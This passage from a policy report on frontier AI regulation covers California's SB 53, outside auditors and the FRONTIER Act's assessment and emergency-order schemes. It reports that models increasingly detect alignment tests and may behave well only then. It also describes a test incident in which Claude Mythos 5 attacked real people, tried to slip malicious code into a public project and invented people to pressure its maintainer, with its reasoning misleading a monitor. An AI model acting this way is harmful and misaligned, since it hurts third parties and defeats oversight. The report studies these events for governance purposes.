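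A law that requires companies to follow their safety plans, but sets no minimum standard for those plans, may make them even vaguer. Each specific commitment adds legal risk, so the law rewards companies for promising less. For example, a company could write that it "may consider" pausing, which is almost impossible to violate, instead of promising to pause.

Some frameworks were becoming vaguer before SB 53 took effect. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI doubling the pace of AI research, but later removed the number. The companies might have made these changes because of what they had learned, but neither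 explained them well enough for outsiders to tell.

### What has happened under SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first accusation that a developer had violated it came within weeks. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model and that OpenAI had not applied them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one couldn't. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

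The Midas Project's reading of the framework seems to be the better one. The list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, with no condition about the model's ability to work independently. That condition comes from a nearby passage describing the risk. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

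California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the state does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December. Other developers therefore have little idea how strictly they must follow their own plans. Still, disclosure gave outsiders a basis for seeking enforcement. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the plan and a safety report on the model.

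Also in February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since otherwise Anthropic might fall behind and safety would suffer. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. According to its record of policy changes, in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of those reports.

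The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if other developers did not. In the LessWrong discussion of the new policy, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying the old policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

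SB 53 did not prevent the change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law lets companies adopt a plan of their choice and change it as needed, provided they don't violate it or lie about it. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind.

The law's one clear effect so far is that companies now write separate plans for regulators. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its main policy. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties in California and the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its safety work, including practices that go beyond the law. A company's strongest promises could therefore be in a document that the state can't enforce. Lawmakers could avoid this by treating every published safety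 commitment as part of the legal framework, though companies might then publish fewer of them.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness, because it triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State officials had to use other means, and on August 4 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a multistate letter to OpenAI. Later that month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) noted that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

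### Amodei's shift from disclosure to binding rules

Publishing a safety plan costs far less than the safeguards themselves, such as monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs. It is also quick, since the largest developers already have plans. Regulators can then copy the best ideas, and companies can't easily claim that a measure is impossible if a competitor already promises it.

Another reason Anthropic supported transparency laws, Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was that disclosure would provide the evidence for better rules later. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real risks.

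By June 2026, when he published the essay, he thought that time had come. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. Unlike any disclosure law, his proposal would take the final decision away from the developer by letting the government block models that posed unacceptable risks.

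The evidence since then mostly supports him. Published plans have helped outsiders catch possible violations, and OpenAI's seems to have contributed to a delay. But developers still choose the thresholds, interpret them and decide when they have done enough. The public also may not see the most important parts, because the FRONTIER Act would let developers redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and their "risk-prevention mechanisms", although the Commerce Department would receive the full text.

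Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Sacks later argued that Anthropic's draft bill would favour well-funded companies. His argument is a good reason to be careful about which companies the rules cover, but it doesn't make voluntary thresholds more reliable.

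After OpenAI's pause in August, a Google DeepMind employee gave Business Insider a simpler argument for binding rules, The Next Web reported. The employee said that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

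## Can outside auditors find what developers miss?

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether they have followed their safety plans and whether the plans are good enough. Outside auditors could check both. In 2026, several outside groups got a close look inside OpenAI and Anthropic and found problems that the companies had missed or understated. But the companies didn't have to act on these findings, and identifying a particular flaw is much easier than judging whether a company is safe enough overall.

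### Three kinds of outside check

| Check | What it asks | Who does it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | An outside firm | Required in Illinois; yearly under the FRONTIER Act |
| IVO assessment | Are the developer's safeguards adequate? | A private body with a government licence | At least every six months under the FRONTIER Act |
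| Embedded evaluation | Whatever the developer and the evaluator agree on | Outside researchers with continuing, employee-like access | Voluntary |

The compliance audit is the simplest of the three. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material departures and examine the developer's internal controls. The developer could not make payment depend on the result. An audit like this might have settled the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could have examined how OpenAI's staff understood the rule when they approved the release.

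Illinois's SB 315 already requires a compliance audit, which checks whether a company followed its own plan. If the plan is weak, the audit can only confirm that the company followed it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, and an auditor would then have started checking the company against the new policy.

### How the IVO scheme would work

The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire an IVO, which would judge the safeguards themselves. According to King, the idea goes back to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed that governments set safety goals and let licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the scheme works as follows:

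1. An organization applies to the Commerce Department for a licence. Its application describes its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. The department must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
2. The developer chooses a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer can impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO has to disclose any material limits on what it could see.
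3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the government at the same time. The report covers internal use as well as public releases.
4. If the IVO recommends corrective action, the developer has 14 days to describe its response. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer must also publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.
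5. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to report this. The government can order an extra assessment at any time.
6. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order.
7. The department must revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence, relies on obsolete methods or verifies models that turn out to be inadequately protected. An IVO can keep its licence in the last case if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

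This scheme does well on access and speed, but it is weak when an IVO finds a serious problem that is not yet an emergency. The developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations, but nothing in this part of the bill requires it to follow them. It can be fined for things like refusing access, failing to file a response or making material misrepresentations in one. A developer could apparently reply that it disagrees, publish the bad report and continue as before.

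The department's licensing rules must address when corrective action is mandatory. That might help, but the bill sets no clear fine for ignoring such a rule. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Congress could do this by setting fines for developers that miss a deadline for a necessary correction, with a quick appeal for those that think the IVO is wrong.

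An IVO would face little penalty for careless work beyond losing its licence. The bill would protect it from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the bill and the department's rules could not be liable at all. Some protection is sensible, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any assessor and few organizations would apply for a licence at that risk, but this immunity is so broad that a careless IVO would face almost the same legal risk as a careful one.

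### Can anyone measure whether the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO would have to judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each one is. In simple terms, the test is:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

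Suppose a model would produce $50 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 5%. An IVO that estimated the probability at 0.1% would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and approve the model, while one that estimated it at 10% would calculate an expected loss of $100 billion and reject it.

Nobody has a reliable method for telling these two cases apart. The surveys and forecasting tournaments described earlier produced estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe ranging from 0.01% to over 20%, although they covered disasters of different sizes. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have data from clinical trials involving thousands of people. An IVO would have no comparable data on catastrophes.

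The formula would be flawed even if the estimates were accurate. A model with $500 billion in benefits could have almost a 50% chance of causing the same trillion-dollar catastrophe and still pass. The developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, while many of the victims might never have used the model. And once a model passes, the standard doesn't require further safeguards, however cheap they are. If the model with $50 billion in benefits had a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, a $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, but the developer could leave it out.

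Congress could fix much of this by setting a maximum level of risk that no benefit can justify, and by requiring any safeguard whose cost is clearly small compared with the harm it prevents. British workplace safety law has long used a test like the second requirement. The second requirement is also easier to apply, because an assessor can often tell that a safeguard would help without knowing the total risk.

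IVOs would probably do better by checking narrower claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring covers every internal agent, or that nobody can copy the model weights without two employees' approval. An outsider with enough access can test both claims. The Commerce Department has to set minimum requirements for IVO assessments, and it could require developers to state claims like these for the IVO to test.

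However, some important claims are hard to test even with full access. In research listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) examined 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test could behave well during it and badly elsewhere. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has warned that auditors may certify what nobody can yet assess. Official approval could then be worse than none if it made the government less cautious.

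Part of the solution is for auditors to state how much confidence their work justifies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier developers, has proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from short audits of a single system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. If a report had to state its level, lawmakers could tell when "no problems found" was based on only a two-week audit.

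### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has spent much of 2026 examining how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI at Anthropic. If the speedup is large, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work alone.

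METR then got much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to long extracts published by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed METR scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about how much research AI did by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff.

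METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain overall than this interval suggests, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

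METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in research had probably caused most of it, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no convincing sign that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would slow progress in the next 12 months. This last finding is fairly shaky, because METR changed its view of these limits several times during the study as it got more information.

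Some of the evidence was weaker than the benchmark scores. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that were literally true, the pace of progress should have much more than doubled, unless something other than staff time was limiting it. METR said the self-reports were hard to interpret. It also warned that the index covers tasks with checkable answers, so progress on vaguer work might be slower, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But some growth rates had risen again recently, so the estimate could also be too low.

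METR's central estimate is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, as summarized by Benzinga (2026). The report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR instead compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace, and attributed only a majority of the increase to AI. If AI caused just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.45, and AI would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast. If AI caused the whole increase, it would have made progress 1.9 times as fast, which is still below two.

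After seeing a private version of the August report and other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders without that access would struggle to reach the same conclusion, because much of the evidence came from unreleased models.

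Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The public can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It reported that they did, and acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

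McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. The second reason is serious because publishing ways to speed up AI progress would increase the danger that METR was studying. Redactions are not always this extensive. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

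The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable compromise for IVO reports. The public would get a redacted version, while the Commerce Department and the Attorney General could see the full report and the supporting evidence. Officials could challenge a redaction that seemed too broad, and the department would have 30 days to review it. This would work as a check only if the department had staff who could understand the evidence.

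Despite its exceptional access, METR also had no say in what Anthropic did next. Within days of METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this decision was incompatible with METR's estimate, and METR's Ajeya Cotra had already said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic has some room to disagree because acceleration can be measured in different ways, but the company was again interpreting its own threshold.

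### The first embedded evaluators

METR's study was separate from the embedded evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't examine.

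Early results support this argument. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring while OpenAI was already expanding the system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it later patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

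The terms have since improved somewhat. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, following an accord between AI companies and the White House. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo has promised public reports but had no findings from the pilot when it announced the agreement on November 16.

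Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo's access, for example, is "scoped", meaning it covers agreed areas. That may be enough to answer Apollo's questions, but it is less useful for finding problems that neither side thought to ask about, which is one of the main reasons for having someone inside the company.

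### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial with the state's pollution regulator. The state already required certain factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as developers would choose their IVOs under the FRONTIER Act.

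The trial covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many reported readings just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. It also led factories to reduce their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

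Because the changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. It also relied on inspectors repeating measurements at the same chimneys to check whether auditors had told the truth. AI auditing mostly lacks such a check because nobody can repeat a measurement of catastrophic risk in that way. This makes it harder to catch a lenient IVO and harder to pay one for accuracy.

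One feature of the FRONTIER Act resembles the repeated measurements. The government could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the developer would still choose the IVO. King argues that competition would reward good work, because no developer wants an IVO known to be slow or incompetent. Developers might also avoid one known to be strict. Credit rating agencies competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated, and the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

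A better design would have large developers pay into a common fund. The Commerce Department would use the fund to pay IVOs and would assign them to companies for fixed terms. The bill already makes large developers pay registration fees, so collecting the money would not be difficult. With only a few very large developers, the department could rotate IVOs among them every two or three years. Each new IVO would have a reason to look for what the previous one missed, though it would spend its first months learning how the company works.

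The voluntary evaluations raise the same concern. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably struggle to show the independence from the AI industry that an IVO licence requires. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, but AI companies give it free use of their models and can withdraw that access after an unwelcome report. A legal right of access would remove the pressure this puts on METR.

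### Are there enough auditors?

The teams are still very small. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each to review OpenAI's monitoring, and Apollo is sending six people. After Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-level access in October, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's field sells security testing, but his comparison with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners, is fair.

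Auditors may find it harder to recruit experts than to raise money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, or about $400 million a year together. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, $100 million a year. But most people who understand how to train a frontier model work for a frontier developer. King expects IVOs to recruit former employees of these companies. Those recruits would know where to look for problems, but some would own shares in their old employer or hope to return to it.

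Rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before an assessor could join a company they had assessed would reduce this conflict but make recruitment harder. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are. A shortage of IVOs would also weaken the threat of losing a licence. If only two could assess the largest developers, both would know that the department would hesitate to close either of them.

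## Could a government block or halt a dangerous model in time?

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but stopping it takes legal power. Lawmakers have two main options. They can create an approval system, which bars a developer from releasing a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough, or an emergency-order system, which lets the developer go ahead unless the government shows that the model is dangerous. Congress has enacted neither for frontier models, although officials have already halted two models by other means.

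### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe. The model would stay off the market if the developer had to show that the chance was below 5%, but would go on sale if the government had to show that it was above 50%. The two rules would give opposite results for any model with an estimated risk between 5% and 50%.

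Many frontier models may fall in that range. OpenAI's admission in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra could alone have justified refusing approval. It probably wouldn't have justified an emergency order, because failing to rule out a danger doesn't show that it exists.

The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for problems. A developer that needs approval has to run convincing tests to get it, whereas one that fears only an emergency order has a reason to avoid tests that might give the government evidence for one. But approval relies on what people know before release, while an emergency order can respond to later discoveries, such as a new way around a model's safeguards.

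### Approval on the aviation model

Amodei modelled his June 2026 proposal for mandatory testing on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft. A government agency, or private bodies it authorizes, would test models, and the government could block or reverse a release. It could use this power only for the four dangers he named (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

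To get a new aircraft design approved, a manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which safety standards apply and how it will show that the design meets them. It then gathers evidence from engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights, and the FAA reviews it. The FAA can still ground the aircraft after approving the design. Drug approval is similar in that a company tests a drug on a few people, then on larger groups, before regulators decide whether to approve it. Amodei says this process typically takes seven to eight years for a drug candidate.

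Much of this would work for AI. Developers could produce the safety evidence at their own expense, release a model to a few users first, and seek fresh approval for major changes. But aviation regulators also expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and AI regulators have no such numerical target. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the measured failure rates of its parts. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. If a developer saw no dangerous acts in 1,000 test runs, it could be about 95% confident only that the true rate was below 0.3%. A model that carried out a million tasks a day could still commit almost 3,000 dangerous acts a day at a rate below that limit.

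Aviation approval also fails sometimes. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Two days after the second crash, in March 2019, the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the aircraft the next day, after China and the European Union had done so. The approval process had missed the flaw, and the agency then hesitated when it had to justify a halt.

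The bill in Congress that comes closest to an approval system is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review it, which could be extended by another 30, and release would generally depend on the developer following the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but apparently not loss of control or automated research. Because the bill would require review only before release, a company could keep using a dangerous model internally.

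President Trump's executive order of June 2 had been much more limited. It called for a voluntary system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to their models, and it ruled out mandatory approval.

Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than the proposal in its chief executive's essay. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge to order it, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government would bear the burden of proof. The danger would have to be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, so automated research alone would no longer be grounds for halting a model. Other proposals were less developed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted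 a power to block releases. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### What safety tests miss

An approval system can only be as good as its tests. In July 2026, the behavior of AI models during a test surprised one of the most experienced government testers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks, and had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions that agents took against real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and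 invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

US officials had let approved organizations resume using Mythos 5 less than four weeks earlier. They had been concerned that users might get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, so they had little reason to look for this behaviour. AISI wasn't looking for it either. The actions began on July 25, and AISI noticed them on July 28 only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

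The incident illustrates several problems that an approval system would face.

**Weak elicitation.** Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 50 attempts, ten attempts have only about an 18% chance of revealing this, while 200 have about a 98% chance. A determined attacker could try thousands of times. AISI tested with open internet access and fewer filters to avoid underestimating the models, but this also let the agents reach real people. It has since tightened its controls on internet access, which may make some tests less realistic.

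Two earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests. But AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had already listed this as a limit of AISI's methods, along with the small range of situations AISI could test.

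Mythos 5 shows that bad behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A developer seeking approval might therefore argue that its model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real person outside the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model thought nothing was real.

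Developers do not test for every danger before release. Anthropic examined four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation.

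Testers can often measure a behavior once they know to look for it. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reported that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Regulators could add a test like this after each incident, much as aviation regulators learn from crashes, but each test would come too late to prevent the incident that prompted it. An approval law should therefore also require evidence that the developer can contain a model that misbehaves, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on predicting how the model will behave.

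### Emergency orders

The US government has shown that it can halt a model within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, the company shut off both models for every customer that night. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

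Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. It believed the concern was a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the bypass had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its complaint about the process seems fair.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would create a more orderly process by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that its development, release or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover unreleased models, which a pre-release review might never reach. An order could also be partial, for example banning one use or requiring a particular safeguard.

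The U.S. House of Representatives text defines "imminent" too loosely. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. So a model that poses a material risk today might qualify even if no disaster is close. A hostile Secretary could use this definition against almost any powerful model, though a cautious one might still wait for clear signs of an approaching disaster. Congress could fix this by requiring a substantial chance of catastrophe within a set period.

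The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgment and last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer could ask the department for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. After that, a federal court in Washington could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could face up to ten years in prison.

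Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on those grounds would be unenforceable. This is meant to prevent improvised orders, but it might not have prevented the June directive, because officials could have said that they were worried about foreign access to sensitive technology and had made no judgment about imminent catastrophe. The clause could also conflict with shutdown powers in other laws, unless those laws expressly referred to section 8.

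### From first warning to halted model

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it uses internally has been deceiving its monitors in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The bill's deadlines would apply as follows if the Secretary took four days to act, skipped advance notice because of the urgency, and later issued a final order.

| Day | What happens | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
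| 0 | The developer has good reason to believe that the incident occurred | None |
| 3 | It reports to the Commerce Department | 72 hours |
| 7 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | None; four days assumed |
| 17 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | 10 days after the order |
| 47 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide | 30 days after the request |
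| 50 | The Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses on day 52 |
| 140 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days |

The model would be under an order after a week, although the order could give the developer time to comply. The timing would be similar if the warning came from an IVO. The halt could come much later if the Secretary first gave the developer a chance to fix the problem, because the bill doesn't limit how much time the developer could be given.

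A week would be fast enough for a model months from release. In the Hugging Face attack, though, faster detection would have helped far more than a faster legal process. If the reporting deadline had run from when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, the report would not have been due until July 23, ten days after the attack ended. But an order could have come in early June if the warning signs in late May had been enough to trigger a report and the model was large enough for the bill to cover.

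The deadlines also create an unnecessary risk. If the developer requests a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order until the department has decided the case, and the provisional order must still be in force at that point. If the department takes too long, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue another without materially different facts. The developer could then restart a dangerous model. Congress could let a judge briefly extend the provisional order.

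### The AI Kill Switch Act

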